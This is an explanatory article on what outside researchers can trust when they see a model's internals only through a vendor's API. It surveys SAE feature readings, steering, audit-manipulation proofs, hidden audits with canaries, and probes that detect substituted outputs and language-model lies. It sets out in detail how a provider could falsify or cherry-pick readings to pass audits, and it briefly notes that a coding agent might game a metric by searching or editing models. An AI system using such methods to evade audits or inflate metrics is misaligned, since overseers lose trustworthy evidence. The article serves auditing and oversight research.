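# What outside researchers can trust when they reach a model's internals only through the vendor's interface

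## What a vendor's interface shows a researcher and what it leaves out

A vendor interface is a hosted tool or an API (a channel through which one program sends requests to another) that lets outsiders use an AI model while the model stays on the vendor's machines. Most return only text. A few also let researchers read or alter the model's internals: the weights, the numbers learned in training; the activations, the numbers a layer produces while processing a particular text; the gradients, which measure how the output would change if the weights or activations changed slightly; and anything computed from these. Interpretability researchers use internals to work out how a model arrives at an answer. Auditors use them to look for knowledge or tendencies that did not show up in the answers they sampled.

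When a company keeps a model's weights private, outside researchers who study its internals depend on numbers the company computed. If the weights are open, anyone can download the model and check a finding on their own hardware.

A researcher might ask to see which features are active on the sentence "We drove over the Golden Gate Bridge in fog", then ask to turn one of them up. Ember, which the interpretability company Goodfire launched as the first hosted API of its kind, took requests roughly like this.

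### Features and steering in small numbers

Suppose a layer's activation for each token (a word or piece of a word) is two numbers, and that for "Bridge" it is (3, 1). A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites an activation as a few active "features", each of which ideally stands for a concept. Suppose this SAE has three features, with directions A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (−0.6, 0.8).

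The encoder multiplies the activation by each direction, adds a constant (here −0.5) and replaces any negative result with zero. A comes out at 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 and B at 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. C comes out at −1.8 + 0.8 − 0.5 = −1.5, which becomes zero, so C is inactive. The decoder then multiplies each direction by its feature's strength and adds the results, which gives (2.5, 0.5). The original activation was (3, 1), so the SAE's error is (0.5, 0.5). Training reduces this error while penalising the total strength of the active features, so that few are active at once. Afterwards, another model reads texts on which A is strong and writes a label for A, such as "bridges".

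Steering means changing the model's behaviour by altering activations while it runs. Turning up a feature can mean either setting its value or adding its direction to the activation. If B is set to 4.5 instead of 0.5, the decoder gives (2.5, 4.5), and adding back the (0.5, 0.5) it missed makes the model continue from (3, 5) instead of (3, 1). *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents doing SAE research, defines steering the second way. Adding four times B's direction to (3, 1) also gives (3, 5), so the two methods agree here. They differ on a token where B was inactive, because setting B to 4.5 adds 4.5 times its direction, while the second method still adds 4 times.

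Real SAEs are far larger. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes three trained on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. A list of features would therefore leave out up to 35% of the variance.

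### The request on its way through the vendor's system

The researcher chooses the input sentence, the feature and how strongly to amplify that feature. The vendor controls nearly everything else, including parts from suppliers whose work the vendor may not have checked either.

A researcher's request names a model, but the vendor decides which checkpoint (exact saved version of the weights) runs. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out that cloud providers may switch to a new checkpoint without changing the name or telling users. OpenAI provides a "system fingerprint" to help users notice changes, but the fingerprint also comes from the vendor. A vendor can also deliberately maintain several versions at once. For the evaluation group METR's (2026) evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI provided both the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version. Converted copies of the weights may also differ slightly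 from the original, and one of the five serving programs compared in *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect* (2026) loads such a copy from its own registry.

The inference software that runs the model can also change the results. *BlockLock* (2026) describes a test on Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, with one prompt at a time and greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token, so repeated runs should be identical. One set-up produced two different texts in four runs with a default Nvidia routine switched on, but repeated runs agreed to the last bit with it off. The choice of serving program can also change test scores. On a set of school mathematics problems, *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) reports a spread of 0.22 percentage points across four programs for one model and 4.55 for another. Busy servers add further variation because they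 process several users' requests together, and the grouping can change how sums round. Differences like these arise inside the layers, so a feature close to its threshold could appear in one run and be missing from the next.

The vendor's code copies activations from a chosen layer while the model runs. Templeton and colleagues used the middle layer and rescaled the activations before analyzing them. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* describes a preview tool, the predecessor of Ember, that read layer 19 of Llama-3-8B. A concept that the model computes only in later layers will not appear in these activations. With a chat model, software also wraps the researcher's sentence in formatting tokens, and Goodfire found that many of the most influential features fire on those tokens or on punctuation.

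The next component is the SAE encoder, whose features depend partly on how it was trained. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same model and data, changing only the random seed that set their starting weights. In an SAE with about 131,000 features, only 30% were shared across seeds. Size seems to matter, since *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports matches for 91.8% of features in an SAE with 512 of them and 54.5% in one with 32,768. The features that fail to return may be less important. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on the small model GPT-2 and found that a feature came back in about three runs out of four on average. Features that nearly always returned carried most of the signal. Those that almost never did were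 rarer, mostly tracked spelling and punctuation, and could be deleted in much greater numbers with little effect. A prominent feature would therefore probably reappear after retraining, but an outside researcher would need more SAEs trained on the same activations to check, and the vendor has those activations.

Labels add a separate layer of interpretation. Goodfire had Claude write them from sample texts, and noted that when an influential feature was active on a punctuation mark, Claude tended to describe the feature as being about the punctuation mark. The public site Neuronpedia hosts a Goodfire SAE for Llama 3.3 70B with its own labels. A Gemini model labeled one feature there ["provide harmful output"]([S23]), and another feature has no label.

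Labels also change while the features stay the same. Neuronpedia has replaced many of the labels for Gemma Scope, a set of SAEs for Google's open-weight Gemma models, with ones generated by a newer program. The same keyword search could return different features before and after the replacement.

A vendor may filter what the researcher sees. Goodfire wrote that it had removed "a significant portion of harmful features" from its preview, along with sample texts and user inputs and outputs that broke its rules, and it invited safety researchers to ask for what was missing. This filtering doesn't affect a study of how a model represents bridges, but it removes much of the subject matter for a study of how a model handles dangerous requests. The researcher also can't tell from the screen whether a feature has been removed or is just inactive.

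The interface usually returns a short ranked list of features. Goodfire's *Quickstart*, the beginner's guide to Ember, ranks features by how strongly they fire. The earlier preview ranked them by attribution, a gradient-based estimate of how much each one pushed the model towards its next token. A feature can fire strongly but have little effect on the next token, so the two rankings can differ. The guide also offered an export of feature activations for anyone who wanted more than the top of the list.

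Turning a feature up, the second half of the request, relies on the same machinery and on further choices by the vendor. In the preview, Goodfire capped every edit at the highest value it had recorded for that feature while labelling. Ember's "Auto Steer" went further and picked both the features and their strengths from a description in words, so the vendor helped design the experiment. Goodfire found that some features steered the model reliably, while others that looked very similar had little or no effect. When steering does nothing, a researcher therefore can't tell from the interface whether the model doesn't use the concept or the edit captured only part of it.

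Remote access alone does not cause these problems. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes a shared research service that also runs models remotely, but its users write their own experiments in ordinary code. The models are open-weight, so anyone with enough hardware can run the same code locally and compare the results.

### Degrees of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) shaped the current debate over how much outsiders need to see. It takes the terms black-, grey- and white-box from software testing and adds two of its own.

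| Access | What the outsider gets | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | Test sets, hand-written attacks, attacks carried over from other models |
| Grey-box | Some internal quantities, such as token probabilities or certain activations | Also attacks guided by those probabilities |
| De facto white-box | Any computation on the model, run remotely, without copying the weights | Also gradient-based attacks, interpretability work and fine-tuning (further training) |
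| White-box | Full use of weights, activations and gradients | Also copying the weights |
| Outside-the-box | Documents, code, training data, internal test results | Review of the developer's methods and data |

The first argument against black-box audits is that there are too many possible inputs to search, so a finite set of queries can show that a failure exists but cannot rule one out. Black-box access also hides whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter in front of it. And a developer who knows the test questions can fix the answers to those and leave the flaw in place. Access to internals could help an auditor test for sycophancy, such as pandering to users' politics. If no classifier could recover a user's politics from the model's activations, that would be stronger evidence that the model does not pander than any number of transcripts.

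Developers have objected to giving outsiders white-box access. Google, lobbying on the EU AI Act in 2021, argued that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, a claim that Casper and colleagues call unsubstantiated. They take the risk of leaks more seriously, and one way they propose to address it is de facto white-box access through a research API. A tool that provides labelled features offers less than this because, although it returns the product of a white-box method, outsiders can run only the computations the vendor has chosen to offer.

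*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) splits access into three things a company can grant separately: access to the model, information about it, and time. The paper uses these to define three levels of access, meant to match the standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

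- AL1 combines black-box access with minimal information.
- AL2 adds log-probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to possible next tokens), fine-tuning, control over sampling, the responses of safety filters, and fuller information.
- AL3 adds full activations and gradients, with comprehensive information.

All three call for at least 20 business days, but outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Charnock and colleagues judged AL2 feasible for companies, but wrote in January 2026 that no outside evaluator had yet piloted white-box access to a closed model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) likewise describes most third-party evaluations as black-box.

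Researchers do not yet use the terms for levels of access consistently. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" for an investigator who has server logs and system prompts but no access to the model's internals, which is close to the reverse of how Casper and colleagues use the term.

### Six questions to put to a finding

An access level describes what a company has agreed to provide. Whether a particular result is reliable depends on more specific questions, and each stage of the request raises at least one.

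1. Is this the stated model? A result about "Llama 3.3 70B" needs the right checkpoint, and often the right serving software too.
2. Are the readings faithful? The numbers on the screen should be the ones that the model and the SAE produced on that text.
3. Are they complete? Filters, short lists and the SAE's own error all remove things, and only some vendors say what.
4. Does an intervention do what the interface says it does? The label may be wrong, or the edit may reach only part of the concept.
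5. Can the work be repeated? Goodfire withdrew its SAE demo and API by February 2026. Company reports are little help here: *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) argues that they typically give scores and summaries but too little for an outsider to rerun the evaluation.
6. Can the researcher publish freely? OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but also that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that rested on non-public information, and it warns readers not to take the evaluation for robust formal oversight.

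Either a dishonest vendor or an honest one can give a bad answer to any of the first four questions. In auditing, manipulation means giving the auditor answers or readings that differ from what the system produces. An honest vendor can mislead a researcher just as thoroughly by removing harmful features, mislabelling others or updating the model, and the researcher sees the same gap in the list either way.

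Ordinary faults and deliberate deception need different remedies. An ordinary fault affects test queries and real ones alike, so researchers have a fair chance of exposing it with a query whose true answer they already know. A deceptive vendor can try to recognise the test and answer that query correctly. Similarly, if the vendor is honest, researchers can rely on a published list of removed features to learn what the interface leaves out, but otherwise they have to check the list as well.

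## Proofs about what a dishonest provider can hide

Researchers have proved several results about how far a provider could mislead outsiders who see only what it returns. Most of the proofs assume that the provider wants to deceive, so they are not evidence that any AI company does. Most also concern classifiers, which sort cases into categories such as "grant the loan" and "refuse the loan", so only some of the reasoning applies to an interface that returns features and activations.

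### One explanation for one decision

*The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares the provider to a bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but tells them it was because of their white shoes. Someone who hears this explanation only once cannot show that it is false.

In their setting, a classifier runs on the provider's server. A user sends an input, such as a credit application, and gets back a decision with an explanation. The provider can legitimately base its decision on some attributes in the application, but it also wants to use others, such as age or sex, without admitting it.

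A good explanation would state a rule: whenever these reasons hold, this decision follows. Such a rule would expose discrimination, because the user could read it and see whether it mentions age. But the user can't test the rule on other people's applications. With one answer in hand, the user can check only that the explanation concerns the right application and that it fits the decision. The attack takes advantage of this:

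1. The provider runs its real, discriminating model and gets a decision.
2. It finds a substitute model that ignores the forbidden attributes and gives the same decision on this one input.
3. It returns the real decision with an explanation of the substitute.

The explanation passes both checks, because it accurately describes a model that would have made this decision on legitimate grounds.

There is always a substitute classifier that uses only legitimate attributes and gives the applicant the decision the provider needs. The crudest one refuses this applicant's exact combination of legitimate attributes and accepts every other combination, but a rule that singles out one applicant would convince few people. There are many better ones. Every yes-or-no classifier that uses only legitimate attributes can be paired with its opposite, which reverses every answer, and exactly one member of each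 pair gives the needed decision for any given applicant. Half of all such classifiers would therefore work, and a provider drawing them at random would need two tries on average.

The trick is easy to see in a decision tree, which reaches a decision through a series of questions. Suppose a club uses one to refuse people who are both over 60 and in disguise. When a 62-year-old arrives in disguise, the provider deletes the question about age and keeps the branch this guest followed. The remaining tree refuses anyone in disguise, so the provider tells the guest that the disguise was the reason.

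A single query can never expose this, but a second one can if it shows that a 49-year-old in the same disguise gets in. Le Merrer and Trédan call two inputs with identical legitimate attributes but different decisions an incoherent pair. A model can produce such a pair if and only if it uses the forbidden attributes. An auditor who tried every possible input would therefore find any violation, but a realistic number of attributes creates too many inputs to try.

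To see how often these pairs occur, Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 small neural networks to rate credit risk on German Credit, a standard data set of 1,000 bank customers. They took 50 customers, gave each one the sensitive attributes of the others in turn, and counted how often the rating changed. Swapping all four attributes (employment, sex and status, age, and foreign status) changed 4.25% of ratings on average. Swapping only sex and status changed 0.27%.

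At a rate of 4.25%, the chance that n pairs all look innocent is (1 − 0.0425)^n, which drops below 1% at about 107 pairs. The paper gives a higher figure, 160. Someone applying for a loan could not test either number of pairs, especially if the provider limits queries, but an organised audit could.

Suppose a researcher uses a feature interface to examine the word "Bridge" in the earlier example. An honest vendor would return feature A at 2.5 and feature B at 0.5. A dishonest one could return A alone, or list a harmless feature in place of B. The researcher can check little beyond whether the list looks plausible for the sentence, so the argument about single answers also applies here. If anything, the vendor has an easier job than the bouncer. Le Merrer and Trédan deliberately required explanations to be complete and coherent, and pointed out that incomplete ones, such as a short list of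 features, would be easier to fake.

The guarantee of eventual detection does not apply to feature lists. It holds only when explanations imply the decision and decisions exclude each other. For example, if white shoes are the reason for a refusal, nobody in white shoes should get in. A feature list does not imply a particular next word, because the list is short and the SAE misses part of the activation. Two sentences can share their ten strongest features and lead to different next words without any deception. A researcher could therefore send any number of queries without finding a contradiction that proves a reading false.

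Feature readings have one advantage over explanations because they have a right answer. Several explanations of a loan refusal may be defensible, but a given checkpoint and SAE produce the same numbers for the same text, apart from small numerical differences. Anyone with both could expose a false reading by recomputing it, but outsiders don't have the weights of a closed model.

### How few answers a provider has to change

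Audits usually rest on many queries, and *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many answers a provider would have to falsify to pass a fairness audit. The audit measures the gap d, which is the share of "yes" decisions in one group minus the share in another. The provider passes if |d| is at most a tolerance ε.

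Changing one answer changes one group's share by 1 divided by the number of queries from that group. The change is largest in the smaller group, which has n_min queries. To bring the gap down to the tolerance, the provider must therefore falsify at least

⌈(|d| − ε) × n_min⌉

answers, where the brackets mean rounding up. Take an audit of 400 queries, 200 from each group, and a provider whose gap is 0.01 over the tolerance. Since 0.01 × 200 = 2, two false answers out of 400 turn a fail into a pass. If the smaller group supplied only 40 of the queries, one false answer would be enough.

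The auditor can respond by mixing in canaries, queries whose true answers the auditor already knows. If the provider falsifies m of n answers, the chance that at least one of k canaries exposes it is

1 − (1 − q × m/n)^k

where q is the chance that the provider fails to recognise a canary for what it is. With 20 canaries that the provider can't recognise at all (q = 1), this gives 1 − (1 − 2/400)^20, or about 10%. If the provider recognises one canary in five, it falls to about 8%. An even chance of catching the two false answers would take 139 canaries, more than a third of the audit.

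Large lies are much easier to catch. Hiding a gap of 0.30 would take 60 false answers, and the same 20 canaries would expose them 96% of the time.

The same arithmetic applies to a common kind of interpretability measurement. Suppose a researcher counts how often a feature fires on 200 prompts about medicine and 200 about weapons. The difference between the two rates is a gap of the same form, and a vendor could change it by 0.01 by suppressing the feature on two prompts. Few researchers would base a conclusion on a difference of 0.01, and erasing a large difference would take many false readings. Finding canaries is the harder problem. Godinot and colleagues suggest getting the true answers from crowdworkers or the provider's own public API, but crowdworkers can't say how strongly a feature fired inside a closed model, and the public API normally doesn't return that information.

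### Hiding the audit among other queries

The protocol that Godinot and colleagues propose, R²esPIR, is meant to stop a provider from fixing only the cases an auditor looks at, as Reuters reported that Meta did with regulators' searches of its Ad Library. It has four steps:

1. The auditor and the provider agree on a large candidate set of inputs.
2. The provider runs its model on all of them, stores the answers in a table, and sends the auditor a cryptographic digest, a short code that commits it to that table.
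3. The auditor picks a random sample and fetches only those answers, without the provider learning which ones.
4. The auditor computes the gap on the sample.

The third step uses private information retrieval. In simplified form, the auditor writes a list of zeros with a single 1 at the position of the answer it wants, then encrypts each entry. The provider multiplies each stored answer by the matching encrypted entry and adds up the results, which this kind of encryption lets it do without decrypting anything. The zeros remove every other answer, so the sum decrypts to the wanted one. Because the provider processes every stored answer in the same way, it can't tell which one the auditor wanted.

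Their main theorem gives a number of false answers that is enough for the provider to pass with probability at least 1 − δ:

⌈(|d| − ε + √(2 ln(4/δ) / n_min)) × N_min⌉

Here d is the gap over the whole candidate set, and N_min is the size of the smaller group in that set. The square root is a safety margin. The provider doesn't know which sample the auditor will draw, so it has to push the gap well below the tolerance so that even an unlucky sample passes.

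If the earlier audit's 400 queries are drawn from a balanced candidate set of 2,000, and the provider wants a 95% chance of passing, the margin is about 0.21. The formula then gives 220 false answers, where two were enough before. Twenty perfect canaries would now expose the provider 90% of the time, up from 10%.

This overstates the protection, because the theorem gives a number of false answers that is enough to pass, and a provider may pass with fewer. Ten false answers would bring the gap over the whole candidate set down to exactly the tolerance, and the provider would then pass at best about half the time. Ten out of 2,000 is the same proportion as two out of 400, so the canaries would do no better than before. If the auditor hides the sample, the provider must either take a chance on which inputs the auditor draws or falsify a larger share of its answers. It might well take that chance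 if it only needs to get lucky once.

The same issue affects the tests. Godinot and colleagues calculated detection rates for seven combinations of data set and protected attribute, with a provider that wanted to hide half of its gap. Three of them show the range:

| Data set and attribute | False answers, ordinary audit | False answers, hidden audit | Caught with 50 canaries, ordinary | Caught with 50 canaries, hidden |
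|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (US data on reoffending), race | 39 | 156 | 68% | 90% |
| Credit card default, gender | 38 | 152 | 20% | 36% |
| HateDay (social media posts), language | 7 | 26 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

Detection roughly doubled in most settings because the simulated provider falsified about twice the share of answers that it did in the ordinary audit. The safety margin was larger than the tolerance, so the provider could not reach its target and did the most it could. In all seven settings, the counts for the hidden audit match, to rounding, what it would take to erase the entire gap. The HateDay figures stayed tiny because the gap was only 0.008 and the smaller group made up 8% of the candidate set.

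The cryptography is fast. Fetching an answer took about 1 millisecond from a 128-kibibyte table and 3.6 seconds from an 8-gibibyte table. The provider doesn't have to change its model, but it must run the model on the whole candidate set, which was twice the size of the audit in these tests.

The protocol can't prove that the table came from the model the public uses. The digest stops the provider from changing the table later, but the provider can fill it with doctored answers at the start. The provider also knows the candidate set, so it can make the model behave well on those inputs and differently on all others. Running the model on encrypted queries would remove the need for a shared candidate set, but it is far slower and often requires adapting the model.

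A vendor could precompute feature readings for a fixed list of prompts in the same way. Precomputing would work less well for steering experiments, because a researcher usually chooses each edit after seeing what the last one did.

### Switching models after the audit

A provider could also answer every query truthfully and then replace the model. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) studies this case, using a framework that Yan and Zhang introduced in 2022. The auditor can repeat old queries at any time, so the replacement has to reproduce every recorded answer. The provider can choose the replacement's answers to all other inputs, but the auditor knows what kind of model the provider uses, such as a decision tree, and can rule out any replacement whose answers no model of that kind could produce.

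How much this knowledge helps depends on how flexible the model is. If the model can produce any pattern of answers and the auditor has queried 10% of each group, the replacement could answer yes for the remaining 90% of one group and no for the remaining 90% of the other, or the reverse. Both replacements would agree with the audit, but their gaps would differ by 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8, out of a possible 2. In general, the difference is 2 minus the two shares queried. Only the shares matter, so choosing queries cleverly protects the auditor no better than sampling at random in the same proportions. The same result holds if the auditor doesn't know what kind of model is in use.

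Few real models are that flexible. To study the cases in between, Godinot and colleagues (2024) use a toy model that memorises the answers to a certain number of inputs and returns no for all others. With 1,000 possible inputs and a model that can memorise 500, the gap can still change by about 1 even after the best-chosen 300 queries. With 100 queries and a model that can memorise more than 700, the best-chosen set is no better than a random one.

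They then tried linear models, perceptrons (simple neural networks), decision trees and gradient-boosted trees on three data sets, with 500 settings in all. They measured each setting's capacity by how well it could fit random labels. Settings with more capacity let the provider change the gap more after an audit. On the two larger data sets, the settings that predicted best on new data allowed only small changes, so an honest provider would probably end up with a model that is easy to audit. But in most cases, choosing the setting that was hardest to audit would have reduced accuracy by less than 1%, a loss that a dishonest provider could easily accept.

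Godinot and colleagues (2024) conclude that auditors can't do better than random sampling on the large models now in production. Their experiments covered only small models on tabular data, but the worry is reasonable for language models because they have far more capacity. Feature readings might narrow the provider's options somewhat, because a replacement model would have to reproduce hundreds of numbers for each recorded query, while a classifier has to reproduce only one. The provider could get around this by storing the old readings and sending them again.

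### When the supervisor sees only text

Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, study what a supervisor can learn from text alone about whether a model is making things up. In their setting, the model is unreliable, but the company that serves it may be honest.

Mason and Anand's first theorem concerns a model that receives only a question, such as "What did Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study conclude about mitochondrial decay?" The honest response is to give the study's conclusion if the study exists and to decline if it doesn't. They count a model as honest if it gives the right response with probability at least 1 − ε in both cases. The model receives the same question in both cases, so its response probabilities are the same. If ε is 0.1, it would have to give the conclusion with probability at least 0.9 and decline with probability at least 0.9, which is impossible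 because the two probabilities can't add up to more than 1. The same contradiction arises for any ε below 0.5.

The theorem assumes that the model stays the same whether or not the study exists. But training data come from the world the model describes, and they may include a real study if it appeared before the model was trained. The result therefore applies mainly to facts that left no usable trace in the training data.

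In the second theorem, the model can consult documents, so it could in principle answer in one case and decline in the other. The difficulty is in training, where the supervisor rewards good responses but can put only limited effort into checking them, and some plausible fabrications take more effort than that to check. The supervisor then sees the same text in both cases and gives the same reward. Mason and Anand argue that the model therefore receives the same updates in both cases and can't learn to treat them differently. They also argue that more reviewers don't help if each one sees only what the previous one passed on.

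Lean, a program that checks proofs, confirmed that identical updates follow from the paper's definitions. The further claim, that a model given identical updates can't learn, rests on an informal argument. The definitions are also open to doubt. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an update depends on the documents the model read as well as on the reward, so the updates could differ even when the rewards are equal. A model might also learn from easy-to-check cases when to decline, and apply that to cases that are hard to check. The theorem does show that rewards for answers nobody can check carry no information about which of those answers are true.

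As a remedy, Mason and Anand propose that providers return the entropy of each token along with the text. Entropy measures how widely the model spread its probabilities over possible next tokens, and it is near zero when one token had almost all the probability. If a provider returns log-probabilities, outsiders can already estimate entropy from them.

The test used 200 questions, half of them unanswerable, and four open-weight models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. Entropy separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.757, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. No feature of the text, such as length or hedging, did better than 0.70. The models' own statements of confidence scored between 0.28 and 0.36, so the models tended to be more confident when they were wrong. Five more models, tested through an API that returned only the five most probable tokens, scored between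 0.65 and 0.88.

The practical gain was modest. With no checking, 75.8% of responses were acceptable. When a checker reviewed 30% of the responses and replaced the fabrications it found, 87.6% were acceptable if the responses to review were chosen by length, and 90.2% if they were chosen by entropy. Entropy's advantage was 2.5 points when the checker reviewed 10% of responses and 3.9 points at 20%. Entropy failed on citations because the models invented references fluently and with low entropy. The paper is also inconsistent about whether plausible fabrications generally have high or low entropy. Anyone who wants to use the signal would need to calibrate it on their own questions first.

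Mason and Anand argue that a model can't easily fake its entropy under standard training, because the entropy values come from the same computation that picks the words. Their argument doesn't cover the vendor, whose software could change the values before returning them. Exported entropy therefore helps a supervisor who doubts the model but trusts the vendor much more than one who doubts the vendor.

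### What each level of disclosure can reveal

A provider may be able to get the result it wants without falsifying any answers. Many models can predict about equally well overall and still disagree about particular people. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (Chou, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when a developer exploits this disagreement. The paper assumes the developer avoids outright lies, because false statements to a regulator or court can bring penalties.

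In what Chou and colleagues call hard manipulation, the developer trains a model normally and then edits its parameters to change a chosen prediction. This can leave everyone else's prediction unchanged. Suppose a model represents two applicants as (1, 1) and (1, 0), and scores each by multiplying the two numbers by the weights (2, −1) and adding the results. The first applicant scores 1 and the second scores 2. If the developer changes the weights to (2, −4), the first applicant's score drops to −2, but the second still scores 2 because the changed weight is multiplied by 0. Chou and colleagues prove that a developer can change the prediction for any one person in the scored data without affecting the others, so long as nobody's representation is a combination of other people's. In practice, this means the model needs enough adjustable parameters.

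They tested this on four standard data sets, two on credit, one on income and one on reoffending. With one exception, they could reverse the decision for any individual in the validation data while keeping the model's prediction error within 1% of the original.

In soft manipulation, the developer trains many reasonable models and keeps the one that gives the desired answer, without any editing. With roughly 2,400 to 2,800 models trained per data set and the same 1% limit, for 4.6% of people in the income data and 48.5% in German Credit, at least one acceptable model reversed the decision. Requiring the models to do well on several measures lowered these shares to 3.4% and 35.0%.

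The method also works on overall estimates. In a study of California wildfires, a standard model attributed 32% of the risk of extreme fire growth to climate change. Choosing among models of similar accuracy could produce anything from −11% to 48%. With the stricter set of measures, the range was 1% to 32%.

How much an auditor can detect depends on what the developer has to hand over:

| What the auditor receives | Edited parameters (hard) | Convenient choice of model (soft) |
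|---|---|---|
| Documentation and outputs | Not detected | Not detected |
| Also the ability to send queries | Not detected | Not detected |
| Also training data and code | Detected | Not detected |
| Also a plan registered before training | Detected | Detected |

Queries don't expose an edit or a convenient choice, because the model that answers them is the one the developer submitted. With the training data and code, an auditor can detect an edit by rerunning the code to produce the unedited model, provided the developer hands over the real code. This doesn't expose a convenient choice, because rerunning the code reproduces the chosen model. To detect that, the auditor needs to know which models the developer planned to try. The table doesn't include access to activations, but other researchers have tested experimentally what it adds.

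These results come from models trained on tabular data, and Chou and colleagues warn that language models may behave differently. But the idea of a convenient choice applies fairly directly to interpretability tools. Paulo and Belrose found that a new random seed changes some of an SAE's features, so a vendor could train several SAEs and publish the one with the fewest embarrassing features. Every reading from that SAE would be correct, and publishing its training code would not reveal the others.

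Chou and colleagues also reviewed 54 laws, regulations, guidance documents and standards, in fields from insurance to forensic DNA analysis. Every field required some documentation, and most allowed a regulator or court to ask for data or code. None required developers to register a plan in advance. For a one-off analysis, such as expert evidence in court, they think registration would add little burden. For products that change constantly, they suggest keeping dated versions, so that an auditor can examine a disputed decision using the model that made it.

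Chou and colleagues write that it may be impossible to tell how often developers do any of this. They argue that developers have an incentive to do it, particularly in litigation. They also note that it could happen unintentionally if a coding agent told to improve a metric searched through models, or edited one, until it got the desired number, and nobody read the code.

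## Experiments that vary how much of the model an auditor sees

The proofs describe what a provider could do without being detected. Several research groups have tested how much auditors gain from seeing more of a model. They built or chose models with a known property and gave auditors different amounts of access.

### A grid of access, data and compute

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, varied three resources: how many of a model's layers the auditor could read, how many queries the auditor could send, and how large a probe the auditor could train. The probe was a small neural network that took whatever the auditor could see and learned from labelled examples to give the audit's answer. They trained probes for every combination of the three, 64 times each with different random seeds. A better-designed probe might do more with the same resources,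 so the scores are a lower bound on what an auditor could achieve with them.

In the first task, the probe had to estimate a classifier's fairness gap. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers that take five numbers and answer yes or no, and made some fairer than others by rewarding or penalising the gap during training. The probe saw between 4 and 100 queries with the classifier's responses. Except with the smallest probes, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. A larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10. Access to the hidden layers, those between input and output, cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This small benefit makes sense because an auditor with enough outputs can calculate the gap from them.

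In the second task, which is closer to the worry about vendors, the auditor sends a query and the developer sometimes returns the model's response to a different input. Suppose the model gives the query a raw score of 2.1, which counts as a yes. The developer looks for inputs that score about −2.1, picks the one most similar to the query, and returns everything the model computed on it. The auditor then sees the wrong answer at a normal level of confidence.

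When the probe received only the yes-or-no answer, its AUROC stayed at about 0.50, regardless of its size or the number of queries. Averaged over all probe sizes and amounts of data, the raw score added 0.08 and the last hidden layer another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, and the first layer added 0.05, plausibly because it is closest to the input and keeps details that later layers lose. With all of these combined, the average AUROC was about 0.69, which is better than guessing but too weak to prove wrongdoing by a developer from one response. That average includes probes trained on a single query per model, which did little better than chance.

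Detection also depended on how carefully the developer chose the substitute response. In a variant of the test, the developer returned the response to the most similar input that had the opposite answer, without matching the confidence. Those inputs tended to lie close to the boundary between yes and no, so their scores were near zero, and an auditor could detect the substitution almost perfectly from the raw score alone.

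Goyal and colleagues argue that a developer would find it harder to fake many layers of activations than to flip an answer. That may be true, but their experiment doesn't test it, because every false reading consisted of real activations from another input. A vendor who deleted one feature from an otherwise correct list would leave a different trace, and the probes were never given an example of that.

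### Why small classifiers are a poor guide to frontier models

The classifiers in the first two tasks were tiny, with layers of 32, 16, 8 and 1 units and 865 parameters each. The largest probes in the second task had about 100,000 parameters for each layer they read, which made them over a hundred times larger than the classifiers they audited. An auditor's tool would be far smaller than a frontier model.

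The probes were also trained to recognize swapped responses, using honest and swapped examples from each of about 1,050 other classifiers of the same design. An outside researcher has no such collection for a closed frontier model. The vendor may have a few related models, but the researcher would have to trust the vendor about which of their readings were honest.

Some of the differences could help the auditor. A yes or no reveals very little about the input that produced it, but a language model returns whole sentences, and a reply to a different question would usually look odd. The score of 0.50 without access to internals therefore probably doesn't apply to language models. It is harder to guess how much the internals would add on a large model, and the paper's only direct evidence comes from its third task.

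### Detecting lies in language models

For this task, Goyal and colleagues used four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The transcripts came from Liars' Bench, a collection of honest and lying replies. In the main set, a user asks whether a simple statement is true, such as that Bishkek is a city. A system prompt tells the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave the wrong answer about a statement it normally gets right.

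The probe saw the question and the reply, but not the system prompt. At the next level of access it also saw eight numbers summarising the reply's log-probabilities and the spread of the model's predictions. After that came the activations of one layer at a time, starting near the output. These are the average scores with the largest probe:

| Model | 100 transcripts, no hidden layer | 3,000 transcripts, no hidden layer | 100 transcripts, one hidden layer | 3,000 transcripts, one hidden layer |
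|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 24B | 0.691 | 0.883 | 0.849 | 0.961 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.788 | 0.932 | 0.930 | 0.984 |
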